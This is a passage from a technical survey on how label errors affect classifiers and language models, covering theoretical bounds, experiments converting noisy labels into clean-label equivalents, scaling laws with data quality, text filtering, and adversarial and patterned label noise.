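where n is the number of labels and V is a version of the VC dimension for several classes. They also proved that, on the hardest problems with this signal strength, no method trained only on noisy labels can beat a limit that depends on κ and n in the same way. This is what "nearly minimax optimal" means. If κ is 1 − 2η, the bound depends on n(1 − 2η)², which is the effective sample size again.

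The guarantee requires that the examples be independent draws from the same source, that the family of rules include the best classifier for the noisy labels, and that the learner find the rule with the fewest disagreements. If errors reverse the most common label for some inputs, the bound has an extra term for those inputs that does not shrink with more data. A method that is nearly optimal on the hardest problems is not necessarily the best on easier ones, so correcting for errors may still help when someone knows how they arise.

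The family must also be small compared with the dataset. A network that fits every training label, including the wrong ones, reduces disagreements to zero, but only because it can fit almost any labels. That makes V at least comparable to n and the bound useless. The theory is therefore consistent with Mallinar and colleagues' finding that networks which fitted flipped labels kept an error that more data did not remove.

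Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by taking a network that had learned to describe images without labels and training only a linear classifier on its outputs. They made no adjustment for label errors. In 2024 this method gave the best results up to then on CIFAR-N, a set of small photographs with labelling mistakes made by people.

### When the best rule is hard to find

These bounds concern how many labels are needed to provide enough information to identify a good rule. Finding that rule with a computer can be much harder.

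Angluin and Laird showed this for rules that require several features at once, such as "urgent if the message mentions an outage and comes from a hospital". With 100 yes-or-no features, there are 2¹⁰⁰ such rules, or about 10³⁰. For the customs official's targets and 10% of labels wrong, their formula requires fewer than 6,000 labels, but comparing 10³⁰ rules one by one is infeasible.

They also proved that no fast method is likely to always find the rule with the fewest disagreements. Their proof translates a hard problem, vertex cover, into a set of labelled examples. Vertex cover is the problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. Each point becomes a feature, and each link becomes a block of negative examples that a rule gets right only if it requires at least one of the link's two features. Each feature the rule requires also makes it get one positive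 example wrong. The rule with the fewest disagreements therefore gives the smallest set of points, so a fast method for finding such rules would also solve vertex cover, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

However, the examples in this proof are contrived, and a learner facing random errors doesn't need the rule with the fewest disagreements. Angluin and Laird found a fast alternative that checks one feature at a time. To test whether an urgent message must mention an outage, the learner looks only at messages that don't mention one. If the requirement is real, none of these messages is truly urgent, so the share labelled urgent is the error rate η. If the requirement is false and would exclude many urgent messages, the share is noticeably higher, and the learner drops the requirement. This method takes 100 checks instead of 10³⁰ comparisons.

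For some other rules, fast methods exist but seem to need more labels than the information bound requires. The best-studied case is the halfspace, a rule that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) studies halfspaces where no input lies within a distance γ of the boundary. With clean labels, the perceptron, a fast algorithm from the 1950s, needs about 1/(γ²ε) labels to reach a target error of ε, which is as few as any method can manage. With a fixed rate of random errors, about the same number of labels still contains enough information, but the paper's fast algorithm needs about 1/(γ²ε²). Reducing the target error tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many labels with this algorithm, rather than the ten times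 as many that the information bound requires.

They also gave evidence that the gap is real. When the target error is small enough, every fast algorithm that uses only averages over the data needs a number of labels that grows with 1/ε². Many standard learning methods work this way, but a fast method that uses individual examples differently might still close the gap.

How much this matters depends on how common the two classes are. *Near-Optimal Bounds for Learning Gaussian Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (2023), by the same researchers, considers inputs with d features that follow a bell curve. About d/ε labels contain enough information. The fast algorithm in this paper needs about

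d/ε + d/max(p, ε)²

labels, where p is the share of inputs in the rarer class, leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on η. For a target of 1%, the first term is 100d. If the classes are equally common, the second term adds only 4d, so speed costs almost nothing. If only 2% of inputs belong to the rarer class, it adds 2,500d. The researchers proved that fast algorithms based on averages can't avoid growth with 1/p² in such cases. For rare classes, then, random errors can cost a fast learner far more than the effective sample size suggests, although its prediction error still falls towards zero as the data grows.

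## How many noisy labels are worth one clean label: the measurements

The effective sample size is a theoretical estimate of how much label errors reduce the value of a dataset. To measure the reduction, an experimenter trains models on clean sets of several sizes, plots accuracy against size, and finds the size at which accuracy matches that of a model trained on noisy labels. The exchange rate is that size divided by the number of noisy labels. If 1,000 noisy labels do as well as 400 clean ones, the exchange rate is 0.4.

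How the exchange rate changes as the dataset grows matters more than its value at one size. If it stays at 0.4, enough noisy labels can match any number of clean ones. If label errors put a floor under the model's error, any number of noisy labels is worth at most some fixed number of clean ones, so the exchange rate falls towards zero as noisy labels are added.

### Fifty random labels for each clean one

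Rolnick and colleagues made an early measurement by diluting clean labels with random ones. They added up to 100 random labels per clean label on handwritten digits, but fewer on harder tasks. With ten random labels per clean label, their best network correctly classified 85% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With five per clean label, a network put the right class among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs.

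Most of the added labels were attached to images already in the training set, so the same image appeared once with its correct label and many more times with random ones. This could have made the task easier, since a network might pool the labels of identical images. Rolnick and colleagues checked this with 2,500 clean digits, drawing the mislabelled images either from those digits or from the rest of the dataset. The results were essentially identical.

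They then varied the number of clean labels at several values of α, the number of random labels per clean one. To reach 90% accuracy on digits, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels when α was 10 and about 10,000 when α was 50.

The theory makes a prediction for this. Among n(1 + α) labels, the correct class leads each wrong class by a share of 1/(1 + α), because the random labels favour no class. With two classes, this lead is the 1 − 2η of the effective sample size, so the labels are worth

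n(1 + α) × 1/(1 + α)² = n/(1 + α)

clean ones. To keep this value constant, the number of clean labels must grow in proportion to 1 + α, and the whole dataset in proportion to (1 + α)². Going from α = 10 to α = 50 should therefore multiply the clean labels needed by 51/11, or 4.6. The measured factor was 5.

| Random labels per clean one | Clean labels needed for 90% accuracy | Total labels | Value in clean labels, by the formula |
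|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 22,000 | 182 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 510,000 | 196 |

If the formula were exact, the two values in the last column would be equal. They differ by 8%, which is as close as anyone could expect, since 2,000 and 10,000 are round numbers read off a graph. Rolnick and colleagues describe the growth in clean labels as slightly faster than linear.

Once a network had enough clean labels, its accuracy quickly levelled off, at similar values whatever the share of random labels. An 18-layer network trained on ImageNet behaved similarly. So these experiments show no limit on accuracy caused by random errors, although for a given number of labels, clean ones always gave higher accuracy.

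Rolnick and colleagues attribute this to how networks train. A network adjusts its parameters after each batch of examples, using the average of the adjustments computed from the individual examples. Adjustments from random wrong labels point in different directions and mostly cancel, while those from correct labels reinforce each other. Larger batches did make a small network more robust. When they simulated an infinitely large batch, by training on the average effect of the random labels instead of the labels themselves, accuracy did not fall as α rose.

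*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (Peng and Jin, 2025) measured the cancellation directly in an untrained copy of GPT-2, a small language model. The adjustments from correct examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.52, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Adjustments from corrupted examples had a similarity of about zero, both to each other and to those from correct examples. With half of the data corrupted, doubling the batch from four examples to eight increased the combined adjustment from the correct examples from 4.2 to 7.9, but that from the corrupted ones only from 1.4 to 2.1. The adjustments from correct examples are probably most similar before training, when the model hasn't yet learned even which words are common, so the advantage may be smaller later in training.

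### Twenty per cent wrong in 2,818 messages

Khan and Misri measured how many noisy labels are worth one clean label at error rates closer to those of ordinary datasets. Their classifier, Laya, has about 395 million parameters and picks one of several options for each support message. They ran 19 fine-tunes (short additional training runs) of Laya, 14 with clean labels and five with labels that included errors. Before any fine-tuning, Laya answered 69.4% of the test questions correctly. Fine-tuning on clean labels raised this to 74.3% with 143 messages, 79.8% with 564, 84.8% with 1,413 and 86.9% with all 2,818.

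With symmetric errors in the full set, Laya lost 0.2 points at an error rate of 10%, 3.4 at 20%, and 8.7 at 40%. The loss at 10% was too small to distinguish from zero, but a loss of up to 1.7 points would also fit the data.

Khan and Misri used a curve fitted to the clean runs to estimate how many clean messages would give the same result as each set with 20% label errors. With symmetric errors, the full set was worth 1,098 clean messages, or 0.39 per noisy message, and half of the set (1,413 messages) was worth 481, or 0.34 per noisy message. With confusable-pair errors, the full set was worth 455 clean messages, or 0.16 per noisy message.

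For two classes and 20% random errors, the theory predicts an exchange rate of (1 − 2 × 0.2)² = 0.36, which lies between the two symmetric results. The match is partly luck, because most of Khan and Misri's questions have 3 to 12 options, and spreading symmetric errors over more options leaves each wrong option with fewer labels. With three options and 20% errors, the correct option gets 80% of the labels and each wrong one gets 10%. Squaring the difference, 0.7, gives a predicted rate of 0.49. The same calculation for 12 options gives 0.61.

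The measurement is too rough to decide between these predictions. Each noisy result comes from a single run scored on 1,065 test questions. For the full set with 20% symmetric errors, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 81.1% to 85.6%. Clean runs would reach those accuracies with about 730 and 1,630 messages, so the exchange rate could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.58. The estimate also depends on how accuracy is converted into a number of clean messages. Fitting one curve to all the measured clean accuracies gives different rates for the full set and half of it, but drawing straight lines between them (on a logarithmic scale for the number of messages) gives nearly the same rate for both, 0.40 and 0.39.

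Khan and Misri also trained a much simpler classifier on the same labels. It counts words and short strings of characters, and classifies text by adding up weights for them. The next table shows the results of the straight-line method for both models.

| Label errors | Points lost, Laya | Points lost, word counter | Exchange rate, Laya | Exchange rate, word counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% symmetric | 0.2 | 3.1 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
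| 20% symmetric | 3.4 | 6.9 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 40% symmetric | 8.7 | 19.5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 20% confusable-pair | 7.4 | 10.1 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The word counter lost about twice as many accuracy points as Laya at 20% and 40% symmetric errors, but the exchange rates are nearly the same. The word counter's accuracy depends more on the number of labels, rising from 52.6% with 143 clean messages to 85.9% with all of them, so losing the equivalent of 60% of the data lowers its accuracy more. The points lost therefore reflect the steepness of a model's learning curve as much as how well the model handles errors.

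The two-class formula is too pessimistic at 40% symmetric errors, although it fits at 20%. It predicts an exchange rate of 0.04, and both measured rates are about four times that. The prediction is 0.16 with three options and 0.32 with 12.

With 20% symmetric errors, increasing the training set from 1,413 to 2,818 messages raised Laya's accuracy from 79.7% to 83.5% and narrowed the gap with clean labels from 5.6 points to 3.4. The gap would shrink this way if each noisy label were worth a constant fraction of a clean one, because accuracy with clean labels rises more slowly as the set grows. Results at two sizes can't rule out that the gap stops shrinking in larger sets. Khan and Misri did not run Laya at half size with confusable-pair errors, the case where the comparison would have been most informative.

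Confusable-pair errors depart more clearly from theory. When 20% of labels have such errors, the correct option gets 80% of the labels and its rival gets 20%, so theory predicts a rate of 0.36 regardless of the number of options. The interval for Laya's accuracy in that run corresponds to rates between 0.14 and 0.29, all below the prediction.

Errors in real labels probably fall between the two artificial kinds. When a second language model disagreed with Khan and Misri's test labels on questions with named options, it chose the confusable option in 18 of 33 cases (55%), compared with the 27% expected by chance. But Khan and Misri had used these same test items to decide which options were confusable, and when they repeated that step without the disputed items, the count fell to 11. The second model's disagreements suggest an error rate of 3.5%. If the training labels had that rate, Laya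 would lose about 0.1 points from symmetric errors or 1.3 from confusable-pair errors.

### Half of ImageNet's labels wrong

Peng and Jin compared datasets of different sizes. They replaced labels with random wrong ones until half were wrong, trained image classifiers from scratch, and scored them on clean test sets.

| Dataset | Accuracy, clean labels | Accuracy, half of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
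| CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.0% | 61.7% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 62.3% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 64.5% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 73.8% | 74.8% |

Accuracy fell by 10 to 19 points on the smaller datasets but rose by a point on the full ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images. Peng and Jin conclude that enough correct labels can outweigh the errors.

Part of this result comes from extra training. Peng and Jin trained for longer when more labels were wrong, so that every model saw correct labels the same number of times. They trained the clean ImageNet model for 300 passes over the data and the noisy one for 600, and they attribute the slight improvement to the extra passes. When they kept the amount of training fixed, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 71.1%, which is still a small loss given that half the labels were wrong.

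The smaller ImageNet sets were not trained the same way. Training on noisy labels was unstable, so Peng and Jin used larger batches and reduced the number of passes to compensate. But a model trains on each image once per pass, whatever the batch size. On 100 classes, the model with half its labels wrong made only 150 passes, against 300 for the clean model, so it trained on correct labels about a quarter as often. The large drop on that dataset is therefore partly due to less training. The 10-class set offers a fairer comparison at a lower error rate. With a third of the labels wrong, the model made 450 passes, enough to keep the number of encounters with correct labels constant, and it still lost 7.7 points.

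It is also unclear whether each photograph kept the same label throughout training. Peng and Jin say the errors were introduced "dynamically", and their pseudocode makes a fresh random choice each time it supplies a label. If each pass over the data used new errors, then over 600 passes a model would be given the right label for a photograph about 300 times and each of the 999 wrong labels less than once on average. The model could then learn the right label for each photograph because it would be the most frequent one. In a real dataset, a wrong label stays the same on every pass, so the result would be weak evidence about permanent errors.

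The broad pattern nevertheless fits Khan and Misri's results. A model with about 13,000 images in 10 classes is on a steep part of its learning curve, where it loses many points if the effective amount of data shrinks. With 1.28 million images, the curve may be flatter. But without clean runs on smaller samples of the same 1,000 classes, we can't convert the 2.7-point loss into an exchange rate between noisy and clean labels.

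Peng and Jin also tested patterned errors on the CIFAR sets, by always replacing a class with the next one in the list.

| Share of labels wrong | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, next class | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 79.0% | 75.5% |
| 23% | 90.2% | 91.3% | 67.7% | 74.1% |
| 33% | 89.2% | 88.0% | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 40.7% | 61.7% | 33.4% |

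The clean accuracies differ by up to 3.4 points between the two sets of runs, even though the set-up was the same, so small differences in the table mean little. When up to a third of the labels were wrong, errors that agreed with each other did about as much harm as random ones. Accuracy collapsed at 50%, where the wrong class had as many labels as the right one, which is also the threshold at which a majority vote fails.

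Rolnick and colleagues found much the same on digits with 20 noisy labels per clean one. When they skewed the noisy labels towards particular classes, accuracy barely changed until the most common wrong class was almost as frequent as the right one. Whether that wrong class was easily confused with the right one made little difference.

By contrast, at an error rate of only 20%, Khan and Misri's confusable-pair errors did more than twice as much harm as symmetric ones. One possible reason is that their dataset is small, with an average of 78 messages per option. At that error rate, about 16 of the 78 are mislabeled as the most similar option, and a model has few other examples from which to learn the boundary between the two. Rolnick and colleagues had thousands of digits per class. If this is the reason, more data would narrow the gap between the two kinds of error, as long as the correct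 label remains the most common one for every kind of input.

### When the next word is the label

Language models learn mostly by pretraining, in which they predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Each token is the label for the text before it, so wrong tokens are a form of label error. Researchers score these predictions by their loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

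Peng and Jin trained GPT-2 on about 9 billion tokens of web text, replacing some target tokens with random ones and leaving the preceding text intact. With half the targets wrong, the loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59. This run needed batches twelve times larger to work at all.

This increase, which they call modest, means that the typical probability the model gave to the right token roughly halved. Even a perfect learner would show most of this increase. If half of all targets are random, the best prediction spreads half of the probability over the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and gives the other half to the tokens that make sense. Halving the probability of every sensible token adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss. The actual increase was 0.72, so the model had learned the underlying text almost as well as it would have from clean data.

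More data of the same kind would not remove the 0.69, because it comes from modeling the training set correctly. But it has almost no effect on which token the model ranks as most likely. Random errors can therefore leave a floor in a model's loss without leaving one in its prediction error, so results about loss don't directly apply to accuracy.

### A scaling law with a term for quality

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. *Scaling Laws Revisited* adds the quality of the data to a standard law:

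L = A/N^a + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and Q is the share of training samples left intact. E is the loss that remains with unlimited clean data and a model of unlimited size. The other letters are constants to be fitted, and γ (gamma) controls how strongly Q affects the loss.

To fit the law, its developers trained 63 models on each of two tasks, one for each combination of three dataset sizes, seven quality levels from 1.0 down to 0.5, and three repetitions. For ordinary text, they used up to 10 billion tokens and corrupted a sample by replacing half of its tokens with random ones. For English-to-German translation, they used up to 2 million sentence pairs and corrupted a pair by blanking out half of its tokens.

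| Task | β (amount of data) | γ (quality) | γ/β | Value of the dataset when half the samples are corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.396 | 0.401 | 1.01 | 50% of a clean one |
| Translation | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.69 | 62% of a clean one |

The fitted formula in *Scaling Laws Revisited* multiplies D^β by Q^γ, so the effective amount of data is D × Q^(γ/β). The paper takes the low values of γ as evidence that the effective amount of data falls more slowly than quality does, but the relevant exponent is γ/β. For ordinary text this is almost exactly 1, which means that corrupting a sample did about as much harm as deleting it. Half of the tokens in a corrupted sample were still correct, so the swapped tokens must have done enough damage to cancel the value of the correct ones.

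In translation, a corrupted pair was worth about a quarter as much as a clean one. The difference may be because blanks remove information without adding false information, though the tasks and models also differed. Bodner's experiment with examples in prompts showed a similar gap between deleting labels and falsifying them.

In the formula, the minimum that loss approaches as data grows does not depend on data quality. For ordinary text, the formula predicts that corrupting half the samples adds 0.31 to the loss with 100 million tokens but only 0.05 with 10 billion. The measured losses followed this pattern closely. The 0.69 that remained in GPT-2's loss came from a different kind of error. Peng and Jin scattered wrong targets after normal text, with nothing in the context to signal them. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, a corrupted sample is full of random tokens, so a model can detect it after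 a few words and make normal predictions everywhere else.

In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that which of two real text datasets is better often changes with scale, which a single number for quality cannot represent. They made 23 datasets from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by filtering it, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite pages. They then trained more than 2,000 models with up to 8 billion parameters and fitted a separate scaling law to each dataset.

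The datasets differed in every constant of the law, including the exponents, and their curves often crossed, so a dataset that gave the lowest loss in small training runs could fall behind in larger ones. If two datasets' curves cross, no fixed number of examples from one can be worth one example from the other. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters differed by a factor of up to 182 between datasets. That figure is extrapolated to the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024, and the largest runs in the study used at most about one four-thousandth as much.

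### Filtering against volume

Developers of language models usually discard most of the web text they collect, giving up quantity for quality, as someone does who chooses a few clean labels over many noisy ones. In 2021, *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* reported that very aggressive filtering of Common Crawl could make a model worse at a wide range of tasks. The paper suggested that this happens because a filter selects for an imperfect measure of quality, and selecting too hard for that measure lowers the actual quality of the text.

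*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimated that the share of documents to keep for the best benchmark results grows with training compute. At 10²³ arithmetic operations, the best share was about 10% for one collection of web text and 30% for another. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplied that share by about 1.4 in the first collection and 1.8 in the second.

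Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, concluded that with enough compute "the best data filter is no data filter". They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter removed pages without common English words and kept 50% of the tokens. The strictest, a standard pipeline called DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes on each version until the loss stopped improving or they ran out of compute, and measured the loss on three collections of cleaner text.

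The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute and the best with the most compute. The change required both a large model and long training. A model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of ever doing better on the unfiltered sample than on the four looser filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens of training. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions.

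The filtered versions lose partly because they contain too little text. DCLM-Baseline leaves about 14 million of the 670 million tokens, so a run of 11 billion tokens repeats them almost 800 times, compared with 16 times for the unfiltered sample. Mohri and colleagues chose this scarcity deliberately to study what happens when compute is plentiful but text is limited. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) also expect heavily filtered text to become too scarce as compute grows. But at lower compute budgets, they found that repeating well-filtered text can work better than using a larger amount of loosely filtered text.

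For now, that second finding is the more practical one. Mohri and colleagues repeated their comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and used the trend to estimate how much compute unfiltered text would need to outperform filtered text in a collection of 240 trillion tokens. They arrived at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 26,000 times the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. This is a long extrapolation, because the full collection is 24,000 times larger than their largest sample. They also tested only five filters, so the result doesn't imply that every document is worth keeping.

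They also diluted the 670 million tokens with either strings of made-up words, such as "hqovl" and "wesqae", or additional web pages with their words in random order. Both hurt small models, but the harm shrank as models grew. At 330 million parameters, after about 11 billion tokens of training, models trained with shuffled pages did better than those without, except when the shuffled pages outnumbered the normal text by eight to one. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, so a model can learn from it that "France" and "Paris" are related.

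### Junk text and false labels

Low-quality text and wrong labels are different problems, so these results do not show that a language model can tolerate any amount of false data. A page of menus and advertisements is poor prose, but it accurately shows how menus and advertisements are written. A model that predicts each token from the text before it can learn to continue each kind of text in its own style. A photograph of a cat labeled "dog" contradicts the correctly labeled photographs of cats, and because it looks just like them, a model cannot learn to treat it separately.

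Rolnick and colleagues found the same distinction with images. Accuracy fell when they added random labels to CIFAR-10's own photographs. It fell only about half as much when they put the random labels on photographs from CIFAR-100, which show other kinds of objects, and not at all when they put them on images of static, however many they added. The labels were equally random in all three cases, so the harm depended on how closely the mislabelled images resembled the test images.

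A model can recognise made-up words at once, so learning to predict them uses some of its capacity but does not change its predictions for normal text. Mohri and colleagues say that harmful text could exist, such as false content that looks identical to high-quality text. They did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl, but they measured only how well models predict text, so a well-written page with a wrong date or dosage would hardly have affected their results.

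## The view that patterned errors set a limit no volume removes

Annotators who take "urgent" to mean "angry" will label every polite report of a failed server "not urgent". With a thousand messages or a billion, the labels would be the same whether the annotators were wrong or the reports really were not urgent. A learner that has only the labels therefore produces the same classifier in both cases, and in one of them that classifier is wrong.

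The argument applies to every learning method. Suppose two possible sets of true labels would produce the same noisy labels but differ on a share p of inputs. On each of those inputs, a classifier's answer is wrong under at least one of the two sets, so its error rates under the two add up to at least p. Its error rate is therefore at least p/2 under one of them, however many noisy labels it learned from.

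Knowledge from outside the labels can rule out one of the possible truths. The results on random errors rely on such knowledge, because their guarantee depends on the assumption that labels are wrong at random less than half the time. Under that assumption, a kind of message that almost always gets the label "not urgent" can't be urgent.

Knowing the error rates can sometimes make labels usable even when most of them are wrong. Suppose annotators miss 60% of urgent messages and wrongly flag 10% of the others. A classifier that predicts the most common label for each kind of message will never call anything urgent. But urgent messages are labeled "urgent" 40% of the time and other messages only 10%, so a learner that knows the two error rates can still tell them apart. Diochnos gives the usual condition for this kind of error, that the two rates add up to less than one.

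### The same 5% in different places

Most learners fit the labels without knowing how the errors arise. For them, the error rate at each input matters, rather than the average. Under Massart noise, this local rate varies from input to input but always stays below some limit less than one half. Diochnos notes that this is more realistic than a uniform rate, because people find some inputs harder to label than others.

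Under Massart noise, the correct rule still has the fewest expected disagreements with the labels. If η(x) is the local error rate for input x, each input that a rule gets wrong adds 1 − 2η(x) to its expected disagreements, relative to the correct rule. This amount is positive while η(x) is below one half, but above one half it becomes negative, and a rule fits the labels better by getting those inputs wrong. In Khan and Misri's test of confusable-pair errors, 80% of the labels were right, so the error rate was below one half on average.

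The following table shows what happens to a learner that finds the most common label for each kind of input, in a two-class problem where 5% of all labels are wrong.

| Where the wrong labels are | Local error rate there | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over all inputs | 5% | 0% |
| On 20% of inputs | 25% | 0% |
| On 10.2% of inputs | 49% | 0% |
| On 9.8% of inputs | 51% | 9.8% |
| On 6.25% of inputs | 80% | 6.25% |
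| On 5% of inputs | 100% | 5% |

The floor jumps from zero to almost 10% as the local error rate passes one half, then falls as the same number of errors covers fewer inputs. The proportional view predicts a floor of 5% in every row, which is too high for the first three rows and too low for the next two.

When more than half of the labels for one kind of input are wrong, more data makes the learner more likely to learn the wrong answer. If 51% are wrong, the majority of 101 labels is wrong in about 58% of samples, and the majority of 10,001 labels is wrong in about 98%. When slightly less than half are wrong, the lower limit on the learner's error is zero, but it is hard to reach because each label carries so little information.

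No pattern of label errors can raise the minimum prediction error above twice the label error rate. If p is the share of inputs whose labels are wrong at least half the time, these inputs contribute at least p/2 to the average label error rate η, so p is at most 2η. A learner that finds the most common label for each input is wrong only on these inputs, so its prediction error is also at most 2η. This bound holds for any number of classes, because a wrong label can be the most common one for an input only if at least half of that input's labels are wrong.

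The ceiling assumes that the model can represent the most common label everywhere. A model with too little capacity has to choose between imperfect rules, and Massart noise can make it choose the worse one. Suppose one rule is wrong on 5% of inputs, all with clean labels, and another is wrong on 8% of inputs, where 30% of labels are wrong. The first rule's mistakes add 5 percentage points of disagreement with the labels, while the second's add only 8 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 3.2 points. The learner will choose the second rule, and more data will make that choice more certain. This could not happen if the label errors were purely random.

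Learning quickly from noisy labels is another difficulty. Diochnos describes a breakthrough by Diakonikolas and others in learning halfspaces quickly under Massart noise. Their method guarantees a rate of disagreement with the noisy labels close to the highest local error rate. If 30% of labels are wrong in one small region but only 5% are wrong on average, the guarantee allows about 30% disagreement overall, although the correct rule would disagree with only 5% of the labels.

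### What an adversary can do with 5% of the labels

An adversary who chooses which labels to change can raise prediction error to the ceiling of 2η. In Diochnos's example, each input is a long list of yes-or-no features and the correct answer depends only on how many are "yes", so the learner picks one answer for each count. To cause 10% prediction error, the adversary selects counts that together cover 10% of inputs and flips just over half the labels for each count. This takes slightly more than 5% of all labels, and the best-fitting rule is then wrong on every selected count.

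The adversary's power here comes from choosing where the errors go. Diochnos also presents a result by Robert Sloan about an adversary who can change a label only when a biased coin allows it, which happens with probability η, below one half. The adversary can then decide whether to flip the label based on everything that came before. But every label has the same chance of being open to change, so the expected error rate in any region never exceeds η. The bound on the number of labels needed is the same as for random errors. Leaving a label correct instead of flipping it can't help the adversary, because that removes one disagreement from the correct rule and at most one from any other.

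Under malicious noise, a coin flip still determines when the adversary can act, but the adversary can now replace the whole example, including the input. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that this sets a minimum error that more examples cannot remove.

Suppose an adversary can replace 10% of the examples, and one message in nine is about gift cards. The learner can file all other messages correctly but must learn from the examples whether gift-card messages belong under "refunds" or "billing". Out of 1,000 examples, about 900 are honest, and 100 of these are gift-card messages with the correct label, "refunds". The adversary replaces the other 100 examples with gift-card messages labelled "billing", so the learner receives 100 gift-card messages with each label. It would receive the same examples if the correct label were "billing" and the adversary submitted "refunds", so it can only guess.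 If it guesses wrong, it misfiles one message in nine, an error rate of 11.1%.

In general, let ε be the share of gift-card messages. Correctly labelled ones make up (1 − η)ε of the training data and wrongly labelled ones make up η. The two are equal when

ε = η/(1 − η),

so no learner can guarantee a prediction error below this value. The technique is called the method of induced distributions, because it compares the distributions of examples that reach the learner under the two truths and shows that they are identical. Being able to change inputs matters because it lets the adversary gather scattered opportunities in one place, until the local error rate there reaches one half.

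| What happens to 5% of examples | Worst-case prediction error with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| Labels flip at random | 0% |
| An adversary may flip the label when a coin allows it | 0% |
| An adversary may replace the example when a coin allows it | At least 5.3% |
| An adversary picks which labels to flip | Almost 10% |

The first, second and fourth rows apply to a learner that picks the best-fitting rule from a list containing the correct one. The third row applies to any learner.

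### Letters, memos and a missing page

Ordinary annotators' errors, like those of adversaries, can gather in one place. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a collection of 400,000 scanned pages that researchers use to test document classifiers. The pages come from lawsuits against tobacco companies and fall into 16 categories, such as letters, memos and invoices. The collection's creators never published category definitions, so Larson and Leach wrote their own. Seven students then checked every page over about two years.

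They found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. About half of the mislabelled pages (5.2% of the total) fitted no category, 3.8% of the total belonged in a different category, and 1.5% fitted several. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. The errors also followed a pattern. Of the pages that belonged in a different category, 84% of the 3,878 labelled as letters were memos, and 87% of those labelled as invoices were budgets.

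The clearest example of classifiers learning such errors comes from placeholder pages, scans that show only a notice that the image is not available online and so fit none of the categories. The notice's wording appears on 494 pages, 375 of them labelled as advertisements. Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all 45 classified each of the 54 placeholder pages in the test set as an advertisement, including 11 that had other labels. The classifiers had learned the most common label for this kind of page, and more pages labelled the same way would only have reinforced it.

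The best published score on the collection, 98.8%, also suggests that models learn the errors. If 3.8% of test pages are labelled with the wrong category, a classifier that always chose the correct category would score at most about 96.2%. A model can score higher only by agreeing with some of the wrong labels. Memorisation probably explains part of this agreement, since 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

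Not all of these errors should limit accuracy once there is enough data. About 3,250 memos were labelled "letter", but more than 23,000 were labelled "memo", so roughly one memo in eight was mislabelled. A model that treated all memos alike would label them correctly. A model would fail only on recognisable subgroups in which most of the labels are wrong.

Larson and Leach warn that software for finding label errors works poorly on such data. These programs train a model on the labels and flag those that differ from its predictions, but a model that has learned the annotators' convention confidently predicts the same wrong labels. Human auditors can also repeat the annotators' mistakes. Scanned cheques appeared under both "budget" and "invoice", and Larson and Leach chose "budget" because more cheques had that label. If the original annotators had usually been wrong about cheques, this rule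 would have made the wrong label official.

Patterned errors can also go unnoticed when the data used to check a model contains the same errors. Cook and Klawa (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, put the same artificial errors into a training set and a validation set, the held-out data used to monitor training. Models appeared to perform well even with 25% of the labels wrong. The paper names no dataset and gives the accuracies only as curves, so it illustrates the problem without measuring it precisely. The same problem occurs with a flawed test set, where a classifier is marked correct for repeating the labellers' mistakes. No classifier can predict random errors, so they would at least lower the score and alert developers.

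### Learners that average

A majority vote ignores a minority of wrong labels, but patterned errors shift an average even when they are rare. A learner that averages can therefore be left with some error that more data with the same rate of wrong labels doesn't remove. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) derives this result for training data that mixes real examples with synthetic ones produced by another model.

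Their simplest case is linear regression, which predicts a number by adding up d weighted features. A share p of the n training examples gets its labels from a synthetic rule that differs from the true one. With many more examples than features, the expected squared error of the predictions is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c².

Here σ² is the variance of the random errors in the labels, and c² is the average squared difference between the answers of the true and synthetic rules. Only the first term shrinks as the dataset grows. The second remains because, with plenty of data, the fitted rule ends up a fraction p of the way from the true rule to the synthetic one. Its predictions are therefore off by p times the difference between the rules, and squaring and averaging that error gives p²c².

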